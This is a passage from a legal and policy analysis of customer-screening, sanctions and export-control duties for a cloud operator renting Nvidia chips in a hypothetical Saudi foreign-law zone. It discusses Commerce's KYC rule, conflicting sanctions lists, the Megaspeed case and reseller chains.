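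Reports on AI training would be much more intrusive. Under § 7.308, an operator would have 15 days to notify Commerce after learning of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. It would have to provide the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the ultimate beneficial owner. It would also have to report the expected amount of computing, start and end dates, chip type, how the model's weights are protected, and any security breaches in the past four years. The operator would have to get much of this from the tenant.

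Commerce planned to set the size of a reportable model separately. Order 14110, now revoked, set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At about 10<sup>24</sup> operations a month, the example tenant would take more than eight years to reach that threshold, so the tenant would not have triggered a report.

The operator might be unable to report a larger tenant lawfully. Article 48 of the GDPR makes a US order no easier to enforce than a Saudi one. The regulation has an exception for transfers that serve an important public interest, but EU or member-state law must recognise that interest, so an American security concern is not enough by itself. Consent in the tenant's contract would not solve the problem, because the tenant cannot consent for the individual who owns it. The guest state could solve it by passing a law, or making an agreement with the United States, that provides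 for such reports.

US law may also be an obstacle. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer, it generally bans giving customer records to the government. If that ban covers these reports, Commerce could not remove it by regulation, and Congress would have to act first.

### Exemptions for operators that monitor abuse

Under § 7.306, an operator could ask Commerce to excuse it from the CIP and the annual certification if it had a good programme to deter abuse. The programme would have to identify warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual activity, and explain how staff detect and respond to them. A director or senior manager would have to approve the programme. Before deciding, Commerce would consult defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. It would consider whether the operator voluntarily helped investigators and took part in an industry group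 that shares data about attacks.

Commerce could also exempt a particular type of account, customer or foreign reseller, and could revoke an exemption at any time. An exempt operator would still have to report large AI training runs. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the order's purpose.

An exemption would let an operator in the example zone collect fewer passports and leave it with less personal data to protect under the GDPR. But it would save less work than it seems to, because the operator would still have to trace the tenant's parent under the export rule. Monitoring for abuse is better suited to catching attackers, whose victims may complain, than to finding out who is training AI models, since a Chinese-owned tenant doing ordinary AI work would give the operator no reason for suspicion.

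### Other designs for checking customers

Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in October 2023, three months before Commerce published its own. They wanted to check far fewer customers, but much more thoroughly. Checks would begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The example tenant would need about 20 months to reach that level, so a one-year contract would not trigger a check. Commerce's 2024 proposed rule has no minimum and covers even free trials.

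Egan and Heim would require customers above their threshold to give providers identity-document numbers, which Commerce left out, as well as birth dates, nationalities and lists of directors. These customers would also have to explain broadly why they needed the computing power. Providers would watch for use that did not fit the explanation and report high-risk customers to the government, including those with strong links to a country of concern. If the example tenant were large enough for the scheme to apply, its Chinese parent would probably make it high-risk.

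A threshold spares small customers, but large ones can try to stay below it. Egan and Heim compare this to bank customers who split up cash transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting limit, and suggest that cloud providers share information to detect this evasion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a customer refused by one provider can also divide its work among several providers or countries.

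Later proposals mostly keep the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have national governments or an international regulator require the checks and inspect providers' records, and would make customers confirm they comply with AI safety rules. Tan suggests applying strict checks to companies on the US Entity List, a list of foreign parties under export restrictions, and their affiliates, with audits when a customer rents more than a set amount of computing power. Tan expects other countries to object to US checks in data centres on their soil. An agreement on a foreign-law zone could settle that objection in advance, but only if the host state accepted the checks.

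A January 2026 draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would go further than Commerce in one respect. It would require US providers to verify their foreign customers and to pass the verification to intelligence agencies and the US cybersecurity agency if the customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity". The draft takes that term from the US tax code, where it includes companies that a Chinese company controls through a majority stake, such as the example tenant.

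The draft's title refers to data centres in the United States, but the duty covers US providers of US products, with no stated limit on where the machines are. A US provider's branch in Riyadh might therefore have to send the tenant's file to US intelligence agencies, which would be harder to reconcile with the GDPR than anything in Commerce's annual form. The draft does not specify what information to collect, how to count indirect owners or how long to keep records, but would give Commerce 180 days to write those rules.

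## When sanctions lists conflict

The operator in the example zone is again the Saudi subsidiary of a US cloud company. Once it knows who owns its tenant, it has to check the owners' names against sanctions lists, which cover people and companies with whom a government forbids some or all business. Governments list different parties and have different rules for the subsidiaries of a listed company. Suppose a government lists the Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the Singapore tenant.

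### Which lists the operator may have to apply

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" persons. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any of that person's property they hold. This property includes present, future and contingent interests, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). For example, a bank that receives an order to pay a blocked person should freeze the money and report it within ten business days.

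Most US sanctions programmes treat a US company's foreign branch as a US person but not its foreign subsidiary, so the list would not bind the Saudi operator directly. (The programmes on Iran and Cuba are exceptions.) But the list does bind the parent, which is itself serving the tenant if its engineers in Seattle run the servers in Riyadh. US law also penalises a foreign company that causes a US person to break sanctions, for instance by having a US bank clear a blocked customer's dollar payment. A subsidiary that used its own staff and software and billed in riyals could argue that the list did not apply to it, but cloud companies rarely organise their subsidiaries that way.

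The Commerce Department's Entity List applies because of the chips. It covers foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence, and it binds the Saudi operator regardless of who owns the operator. Commerce long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so a listing does not clearly forbid the rental itself. The November rule on remote access depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it applies even if the parent is on no list.

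The EU's list would apply as part of the guest state's law, but not automatically. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024), EU asset freezes bind EU companies, EU nationals and others that do business at least partly in the EU. A Saudi company serving a Singapore tenant from Riyadh is none of these, so the agreement between the two states would have to extend the EU's sanctions regulations to operators in the zone.

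Even without that clause, EU sanctions could affect the operator through its staff or corporate group. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026) explains that EU nationals may not provide services that the EU bans for Russian customers, even as employees of a Russian company. The same reasoning would apply to a German engineer in Riyadh. According to Mondaq, EU companies must also make their best efforts to ensure that their subsidiaries outside the EU do not undermine the sanctions on Russia. This would matter if the US group owned its Saudi subsidiary through an Irish company.

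UN sanctions bind states, which then have to impose them on companies. Saudi Arabia must apply them throughout its territory, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter that obligation prevails over any other treaty, including a hub agreement. Saudi Arabia's own terrorism list is ordinary Saudi law, so the guest state's law could displace it in an extended hub, but Saudi Arabia would be unlikely to agree to that.

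### Whether rented chips count as an economic resource

An EU asset freeze forbids making "funds or economic resources" available to a listed party, and it is unclear whether computing time counts as an economic resource. The EU's best practices exempt domestic electricity, water and telephone lines because the user consumes them and cannot pass them on. A tenant can resell computing power or sell a model trained with it, so the exemption probably does not apply. It makes no difference that the tenant pays the market price.

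The European Commission's *Asset Freeze and Prohibition to Make Funds and Economic Resources Available* (2023) supports this reading. The Commission thinks that even a person's labour can count as an economic resource if it enables the listed party to obtain funds, goods or services. Computing power seems at least as close to one as labour is.

The EU has made clear that its ban on certain services to companies established in Russia covers access to computing on AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The ban depends on where the customer is established, not on a list of names. The Commission allows the services for a Russian company's subsidiary in another country unless the parent would be the real beneficiary. If a tenant had a Russian parent, the operator would therefore have to find out who was going to use the trained model.

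### How far each list extends to subsidiaries

OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. It adds their stakes together, so two blocked shareholders with 25 percent each are enough. A company is not blocked just because a blocked person controls it. If OFAC blocked the Chinese parent, the tenant would be blocked too, because the parent owns 60 percent of it.

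OFAC counts ownership level by level and does not multiply the stakes. If OFAC blocked only the individual who owns 40 percent of the Chinese parent, neither the parent nor the tenant would be blocked. If it also blocked another shareholder with 10 percent, the two would together own half of the parent, so the parent would be blocked, and therefore the tenant too. The second shareholder's multiplied stake in the tenant is only 6 percent (0.10 × 0.60), far below the 2024 proposed rule's 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners. An operator that checked only beneficial owners would probably miss that shareholder.

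The EU also uses a 50 percent ownership threshold. It lowered the threshold to "50% or more" in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance*, so a listed party's half-share in a joint venture now counts. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of EM System, a Lithuanian company whose assets two Lithuanian banks had frozen because a listed Belarusian owned half of it. The court held that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption of control over the company and its funds, but that the company must have a chance to disprove it.

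The tenant could try to disprove it by showing that the computing power would not benefit its parent. Under the best practices, a possible share of the profits is not enough to count as a benefit to the parent, but how easily the tenant could pass the resource on does matter. A company that trains AI models would struggle to show this, because it can send a finished model to its parent in an afternoon.

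The EU's list also covers companies that a listed party controls with a smaller stake. In one of the Council's illustrations, which is similar to the example, a listed person owns 40 percent of a company and every other shareholder owns 10 percent. That split may call for a closer look at who appoints the board. If the EU listed the individual with the 40 percent stake, the operator would have to make that inquiry about the Chinese parent. In a May 2026 case about trusts, the court read control to include "all forms of power or influence exercised over assets", even without a legal link (Reuters, *EU can freeze Russian assets held by trusts, court rules*, 2026), and no company register records that kind of influence.

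UN resolutions generally freeze what a listed party owns or controls, directly or indirectly, and set no minimum ownership percentage. The Financial Action Task Force, which Saudi Arabia joined in 2019, uses much the same words in its standard for national terrorism lists.

Adding a company to the Entity List has not automatically restricted its separately incorporated subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 Commerce published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. Just before that date, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10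 January 2027.

The extension is part of a trade truce with China, as the title of DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) indicates, so any new date depends on diplomacy. If Commerce does nothing, the rule should return on 11 January. A tenant that signed a one-year contract in December could then come under Entity List restrictions without anyone adding a name to the list. The bureau estimated that a year's suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure is a poor measure of how many companies are affected, since many suppliers would refuse the business and never apply.

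| List | Which subsidiaries it covers | If the 60 percent parent is on it | If only the 40 percent individual is on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury (blocked persons) | Those at least half owned by listed parties, counted level by level | Covers the tenant | Does not cover the tenant |
| Entity List, with the Affiliates Rule suspended | None automatically | Does not cover the tenant, but is a warning sign | Does not cover the tenant |
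| Entity List, if the Affiliates Rule returns | Those at least half owned by listed parties | Covers the tenant | Does not cover the tenant |
| EU | Those at least half owned, or controlled in another way | Covers the tenant, unless it disproves control | Covers the tenant if the individual controls the parent |
| UN and Saudi Arabia | Those owned or controlled, with no set percentage | Almost certainly covers the tenant | Depends on control |

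### When refusing the tenant satisfies every list

If only the EU lists the Chinese parent and the agreement applies EU sanctions in the zone, the operator can obey every list by turning the tenant away, because the US, UN and Saudi lists do not require it to accept anyone. In most cases where lists differ, the operator similarly loses a customer but does not have to break a law.

Conflicting sanctions lists are harder to deal with if the tenant has already moved in. EU freezing rules override earlier contracts, and according to the best practices, someone who freezes assets carefully and in good faith is not liable to the owner. A court in the guest state would apply these rules, but a court in Singapore or Riyadh might not, and could award the tenant damages. The operator can protect itself with a contract clause that lets it suspend the service if a government named in the clause lists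 the tenant or one of its owners.

The operator also cannot always end the contract and refund the tenant. If OFAC blocked the Chinese parent while the US cloud company held six months of the tenant's prepaid rent, the cloud company would have to freeze the money, even if the contract promised a refund. OFAC defines property so broadly that letting the tenant download an AI model stored on the cloud company's machines might also be a forbidden dealing in blocked property. A careful operator would suspend access and ask OFAC before returning anything.

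An operator may also mistake a customer for a listed person. The EU advises companies not to do business with anyone whose identifying details fully match those of a listed person, unless they are clearly different people. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so the operator may need a birth date or passport number to tell two people apart. The 2024 proposed rule would not require the operator to collect either.

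### When one law forbids serving and another forbids refusing

Refusing the tenant does not resolve the conflict if the refusal is illegal. For example, the EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies from complying with certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, that the EU regards as overreaching.

The leading case on the blocking statute is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, bought telephone and internet lines from Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The US Treasury put the bank on its sanctions list on 5 November 2018, and Telekom cancelled the contracts eleven days later. The EU Court of Justice held that the statute applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to comply with the sanctions. A company may end a contract without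 giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the US sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason.

A court can then annul the cancellation, unless this would burden the company disproportionately. The court must weigh the company's likely losses from US penalties, and may count it against the company if it never asked the European Commission for an exemption. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives operators little certainty because they have to decide whether to cancel long before a court rules.

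The operator in the example is a Saudi company, so the blocking statute would not bind it unless the hub agreement incorporated the statute. If an Irish company ran the hall, the statute would bind it directly. If the United States then listed the tenant's Chinese parent for buying Iranian oil, the Irish company's US parent would want it to drop the tenant, but the tenant could arguably use the blocking statute to stay. If the United States listed the Chinese parent for supplying the Chinese military instead, the statute would not help the tenant, because it covers only the US laws in its annex. The EU reimposed many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, so EU and US rules on Iran now conflict less.

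China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader. It forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and it lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. If the operator dropped the tenant because of a US listing, the Chinese parent could try to sue. The operator could reply that its customer was Singaporean, but most of the loss would fall on the Chinese owner. The threat of a suit is serious only if the cloud company's group has assets or business in China.

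China also keeps an "unreliable entity list". In April 2025 it added 11 US entities and banned them from trade related to China and from new investment there. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), China suspended the measures for another two months from 10 November 2026, also under the trade truce. If the US cloud company were on the list and the suspension ended, its Chinese customers might need Beijing's permission to deal with it. It is unclear whether a Singapore subsidiary's rental of machines in Riyadh would count as trade related to China.

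US antiboycott law can create a conflict with the host state. It forbids US companies from taking part in foreign boycotts that the United States does not support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Unlike most of OFAC's rules, it covers foreign subsidiaries that a US company controls, if the transaction involves US commerce. The U.S. Treasury Department's *List of Countries Requiring Cooperation with an International Boycott* (2026), dated 19 May, still includes Saudi Arabia among eight countries that require or may require such cooperation. The Treasury publishes the list at least quarterly, and this edition names the same countries as the previous one, according to KPMG (2026).

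Under US tax law, a US group with operations in a listed country must report them on a form, according to Orbitax's *U.S. Treasury List of International Boycott Countries Published*. Saudi Arabia's listing does not mean that every Saudi contract contains a boycott clause. In 1994 the Gulf states said they would stop boycotting companies merely for doing business with Israel.

But if a Saudi authority would approve the hub only if the operator rejected Israeli tenants, the operator could break US law by agreeing. It could also break US law by telling the authority which tenants do business with Israel, and would normally have to report the request to the US Commerce Department. A KYC questionnaire that is legal in a US sanctions check may therefore be illegal if a Saudi official wants it for a boycott. US law makes an exception for complying with local law, but only for activities exclusively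 within the boycotting country, so the exception is unlikely to cover a tenant abroad.

### What the operator can do

The simplest policy is to combine all the lists and refuse anyone covered by any of them. It is easy to automate, and it protects the group's access to US banks and chips. Most companies will probably start with it. But the policy fails where a law forbids refusal, and a combined list that included a boycott blacklist would break US law. The policy would also turn away tenants who are lawful customers in the zone, which Saudi Arabia might resent if most of the names came from Washington.

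An operator facing a real contradiction can ask one of the governments for permission. OFAC issues licences, EU member states can authorise some dealings with frozen assets, and the European Commission can exempt a company from the blocking statute. This is the operator's only option that removes the conflict without giving up the tenant. But the authorities can refuse or take months, and a licence from one government does not bind another. EU authorisations must be obtained in writing before the transaction, so an operator cannot serve the tenant while it waits. In a hub, it may also be unclear which authority is responsible. The guest state's authority is the natural choice, but that would have to be in the agreement.

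The operator could instead separate the staff and systems that serve the tenant from everyone bound by the sanctions. Saudi and other local staff would run the machines, the tenant would pay in riyals, and no US parent or EU national would take part. This works best against sanctions that bind only particular people. But it is expensive, and the parent is generally barred from approving or supporting business it could not do itself. Handing the work to a contractor does not help an EU company, because the Commission treats outsourcing services banned under the Russia sanctions as providing them indirectly. Separation also does not avoid the Entity List or the remote-access rule, because both apply to the chips.

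Finally, the operator can stay out of the zone or refuse tenants from countries where conflicts are likely. A company that never serves a customer has no contract to break and no property to freeze. But rejecting all Chinese-owned tenants could lead to the same lawsuit in China as dropping one, and rejecting Israeli tenants to please the host would break the antiboycott rules. A policy with real commercial reasons, such as the cost of checking complicated ownership, is safer if the operator records those reasons before a listing. After *Bank Melli*, an EU company may have to prove them.

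### Whether an agreement can remove a sanctions duty

The operator and the tenant could sign a contract under Saudi law stating that US sanctions do not apply. The choice of law would help a court interpret the contract, but it would not change who is a US person or exempt an H100 from US export controls. According to the EU's best practices, asset-freezing rules also prevail over contracts.

An agreement between Saudi Arabia and the EU member would not remove the US duties either, because a treaty binds only the states that make it. The EU member could not even release its own companies from EU sanctions, since EU regulations rank above national law. If the United States were the guest state, it could issue a general licence, which permits a class of transactions without individual applications. But the permission would come from US law, and a later administration could withdraw it.

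An agreement could make sanctions harder to enforce inside the hall by giving it immunity from inspection and seizure. That would protect a US company's subsidiary far less than an operator with no US ties, because US officials can fine the parent company at home or refuse its next chip licence without entering the building. Saudi Arabia controls its own rules, so it could promise not to make boycott requests in the zone and not to punish an operator for obeying its home state's list. The treaty could also settle which of the two states' lists takes priority, but neither state can waive the UN's list.

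## Tenants who come through third countries

An operator can screen only the companies it knows about. The company that signs the contract for the chips may be in Singapore while the engineers who use them work for a company in Shanghai, with several businesses in between. Many of these arrangements are ordinary commerce, but some exist to get around US export controls, and the operator often cannot tell which.

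### Subsidiaries, resellers and tenants that change

In the simplest arrangement, a Chinese company forms a subsidiary in Singapore and the subsidiary rents the chips, as the tenant in the example zone does. This is lawful in itself. A Chinese company with customers in Southeast Asia has the same reasons to form a local company as an American one does.

Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to such a subsidiary before November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* warns that some exporters may have accidentally broken this requirement because they read too much into a May 2025 announcement that the government would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

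Renting computing power generally needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described the main exception. A company could need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train an AI model "for or on behalf of" a company headquartered in China, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Hughes Hubbard reads the quoted phrase as also covering indirect service. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, the licence requirement depends only on the amount of computing power, regardless of any military purpose.

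A user may also buy through a reseller. Resellers combine small orders, bill in local currency and help customers set up their software, and most are legitimate. The 2026 rule covers indirect access, so an operator that knowingly supplies a Chinese company through a reseller needs a licence if the supply exceeds the same threshold. If the operator's contract forbids resale, a tenant that resells anyway breaches the contract but may not break any law.

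The hardest tenant to catch is one that described itself truthfully when it signed. A Chinese company may buy it a year later, or it may lend spare chips to a business partner. Neither is unlawful in itself, but it is a breach for anyone to knowingly keep supplying more than the threshold without a licence. A tenant that passes on its capacity might itself have to apply for a licence, since the Bureau of Industry and Security extends that duty to any "other party making the transfer".

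According to the May 2025 guidance, the bureau may also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if the company broke no rule.

### How three tests classify the same tenant

If the example tenant moved to a virtual hub, where domicile or incorporation decides which law applies, it would count as Singaporean and its Chinese parent would be irrelevant.

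Under the 2024 proposed rule, whether a US provider must identify a customer depends on whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. The example tenant is foreign, so a US provider would have to identify it whether its owners were Chinese or French.

Under the 2026 remote-access rule, a tenant's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If no other company controls the Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the tenant, the tenant counts as Chinese, and its 1,000 H100s require a licence.

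The table adds three variations. The middle column assumes that Commerce has adopted the 2024 proposed rule and that the operator is a US provider, which the Saudi subsidiary in the example zone is not.

| Tenant renting 1,000 H100s | Place of incorporation (virtual hub) | Beneficial owners (2024 proposed rule) | Ultimate parent (2026 remote-access rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Singapore company in the example | Singapore law governs its content | Foreign, so the provider must identify it | Chinese, so the rental needs a licence |
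| The same business incorporated in California | US law governs its content | Exempt if all its beneficial owners are US persons | Chinese, so the rental needs a licence |
| The Singapore company after a Singaporean company buys the Chinese stake | Singapore law governs its content | Foreign, so the provider must identify it | Singaporean, so the rental needs no licence |
| A Singaporean reseller that rents all the chips to a Chinese company | Singapore law governs its content | Foreign, so the provider must identify it, and it must identify its own customer | The reseller is Singaporean, but its customer's indirect access needs a licence |

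The 2024 proposed rule would treat the California company's account as American and exempt it, despite its Chinese parent, if the parent's shares are widely held and the only person with substantial control is a chief executive who lives in California.

Haslam (2026) reports in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Nvidia sells advanced chips to two California companies with Chinese parents, and that one of them changed its name after its parent was blacklisted.

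An incorporation test lets tenants choose their regulator, because forming a company is quick and cheap. A Chinese AI company could form a Singapore company for a single contract and have the same people do the same work from the same office. If only one of the approved foreign states made providers ask about owners, tenants who did not want to answer would incorporate in another approved state. Under the ultimate-parent test, the owners would have to sell control or move the parent's headquarters to change the result, which costs far more.

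The incorporation test does offer certainty, because anyone can find a company's place of incorporation in a public register within minutes, while the identity of its ultimate parent may be disputed for years. Incorporation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which country's courts may demand a tenant's files, but it is a poor way to decide whom to screen.

### Megaspeed and the Malaysian servers

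Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-documented case. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Trade records showed that most of these products came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Thairath Online, summarising Bloomberg, describes Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

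The remote service was "not necessarily illegal", according to the Times. If Megaspeed was independent and bought the chips for its own rental business, it could generally serve Chinese customers without a licence at the time. The shipments needed licences if Megaspeed was a subsidiary of a Chinese company or was buying for one. Sending the chips on to China would have been a much clearer breach, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect this happened too.

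In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charge against the company.

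Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The inquiry concerned possible false declarations about servers, not US export controls. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police found no offence but warned Alice Huang, the former chief executive, and barred her from re-entering the country, and that investigations continue.

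Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to Crypto News Navigator. It also says that Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia has repeatedly said there is no evidence of diversion.

An operator that checked Megaspeed's ownership might still not have known what to do. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to link Megaspeed, through a complex web of companies, to past investment by the Chinese state. Past investment does not establish who the ultimate parent is now, but it would be a good reason to ask who holds that stake today.

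The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia that March with suitcases of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary, then formed a Malaysian company at the data centre's request. If each server held the usual eight H100s, the company rented about 2,400 chips, about three times what the 2026 rule would allow without a licence.

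Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune (2025). It said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. US law generally allowed such rentals at the time, so they may not have circumvented any controls.

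### The warning signs of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance of 13 May 2025 lists eleven warning signs of evasion. The list is mainly for companies that sell chips, whose "customer" is usually a data centre, but a data-centre operator can look for most of the signs in its own tenants. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the guidance specifically mentions cloud providers outside the United States, which earlier rules and guidance did not.

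The table covers all eleven signs, with the two about past purchases in one row.

| Warning sign | What it may reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received far more since | Demand from Chinese companies that can no longer buy directly | Much about an AI company, since the AI boom began weeks after the first controls |
| A large order comes from a home address, with no other site for the chips | A front for someone else | Bad faith, since some founders register a company at home |
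| The company has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language | An invented business, or a hidden Chinese one | That a company with a good website is genuine |
| The installation address is unknown, or the customer will not say where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | A Chinese parent | Whether an answer, if the customer gives one, is true |
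| The recipient's business does not need many chips, as with a bank or freight forwarder | Onward shipment | Anything about remote use |
| The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | A renamed or related company | A link between the two, since one office tower can house hundreds of companies |
| The user's address is a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company | A shell company | That the business is a sham, since many small companies use such addresses |
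| The buyer is in a country for which chips need a licence | An unlicensed export | Which buyers in Saudi Arabia to distrust, since it applies to all of them |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Chips that will end up elsewhere | Who will use the chips if the data centre does have room |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Rentals to Chinese companies | Whether those rentals are unlawful, or whether the provider simply never asked |

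None of the signs proves a breach. But since wilful blindness can count as knowledge, a company that notices a sign and asks nothing is in a worse position than one that asks and records a plausible answer.

The last sign covers only users headquartered in China, and the example tenant may well be headquartered in Singapore. The operator could truthfully confirm that none of its users was headquartered in China while renting 1,000 chips to a company with a Chinese parent. Since November 2026, a supplier should also ask about users' ultimate parents.

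The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced chips. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power about 7,800 chips, ten times the 2026 threshold. The example tenant's chips would need only about 1.3 megawatts. A small data centre could therefore serve a Chinese-owned tenant that now requires a licence without facing the extra scrutiny.

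### Following a chain of resellers

Suppose a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s in the example zone. It rents 900 of them to a Malaysian company, which rents them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Those 900 chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 14.2 million, which is above the threshold of 12 million, but the operator has checked only the Singaporean reseller.

The operator can ask the reseller for its customer list and for documents about the Malaysian company, but it has no contract with that company and cannot make it answer. Each further link in the chain adds another business that the operator has to trust, and that business earns money only if its answer is acceptable. An operator can probably verify one step beyond its own tenant, and after that it has to rely on what it is told. The easiest remedy is to permit one level of resale and forbid any more.

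The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would not give a provider much more information about its resellers' customers. It would make US providers responsible for foreign resellers that they "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" to resell their products, which arguably includes a reseller's reseller. But the provider would collect each reseller's written procedures and figures such as its number of customers, not the customers' names.

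Contract terms can fill part of the gap. The May 2025 guidance suggests that a customer name the end user, state where the end user's ultimate parent is headquartered, and promise to follow US export rules and impose them on its own customers. A careful operator would also require the tenant to get its consent before any resale and give notice before a change of owner, and would reserve the right to audit the tenant and suspend the service. These terms help even though a dishonest reseller will sign them all, because the operator can then cut off the reseller without proving that it broke export law, and a signed false statement is useful evidence.

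Usage records are harder to fake. The reseller's 2,000 chips can supply 1,440,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the chips' power draw shows that they were busy throughout, but the reseller's invoices to its declared customers cover only 1,100,000 chip-hours, someone other than those customers used the remaining 340,000, the equivalent of about 472 chips running all month. The reseller may have used them itself, but it should be able to explain how.

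Login records are less helpful here. Users can easily hide their location, and Singapore, Malaysia and China all keep the same time, so working hours do not distinguish an engineer in Kuala Lumpur from one in Beijing.

In late 2024 Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought, Fortune (2025) reported the following March. Such an audit can reveal smuggling but not remote access, because remote users don't need to move the servers. An auditor looking for hidden users would need the reseller's contracts, invoices and bank receipts.

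The guidance recommends site visits or independent certified auditors to verify a data centre's statements about itself. Independent auditors would suit a foreign-law zone, where immunities may keep officials out. They enter with the operator's permission, so the host state's promise not to send its own inspectors would not exclude them.

### The burden on honest customers

Many companies that have done nothing wrong face deeper checks. An AI start-up founded in 2023, with a virtual office and a one-page website, shows three of the warning signs. If a venture capital fund owns part of it, the founders may not know who all the fund's investors are, and the fund may have promised not to disclose their names.

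The checks also expose commercial secrets. A reseller's customer list is among its most valuable assets, and the reseller would have to give it to an operator that often competes for the same customers. AI developers also want secrecy, because the number of chips a company rents, and for how long, can reveal that it is about to train a large model.

Confidentiality is a strong objection to giving the operator every customer's name, but an independent auditor could overcome much of it. The auditor would compare the reseller's customer list with the sanctions lists and tell the operator only how much computing power goes to companies with a parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The operator would learn the names only if it had to refuse a customer or apply for a licence. It would have to trust the auditor and pay its fee, which makes sense for a reseller with 2,000 chips but not for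 one with 20.

The burden objection is weaker, because the most useful question is also the least burdensome. An operator could ask every tenant to name its ultimate parent, which any honest company can do, and demand documents only for large orders or where there are warning signs. Its mistakes about small tenants would do little harm. Eight H100s use about 1 percent of the threshold, so even if the bureau adds tenants together, the operator would have to miss 95 Chinese-owned tenants of that size before it needed a licence for them.

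The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried approving data centres in advance. Its 2024 programme, described in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, lets exporters ship chips to approved data centres more quickly, but an approved data centre can still have a tenant whose parent company is hidden.

Chinese-owned companies whose business is lawful may fare worse under shallow checks than under deep ones. An operator that cannot tell who is behind a tenant, or how much computing power it already supplies to Chinese-owned customers, has good reason to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection. If it knows both, it can safely rent 50 chips to a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore, which the 2026 rule allows.

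## Dividing the duty and avoiding duplicate checks

In the example zone, Saudi Arabia, the EU member and the United States could each require the operator to do a separate check of a tenant's owners, sanctions status and customers. An agreement could prevent much of this repetition, but it would have to settle whose check counts and who is responsible for any mistakes in it. Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s.

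### What three separate screens would do

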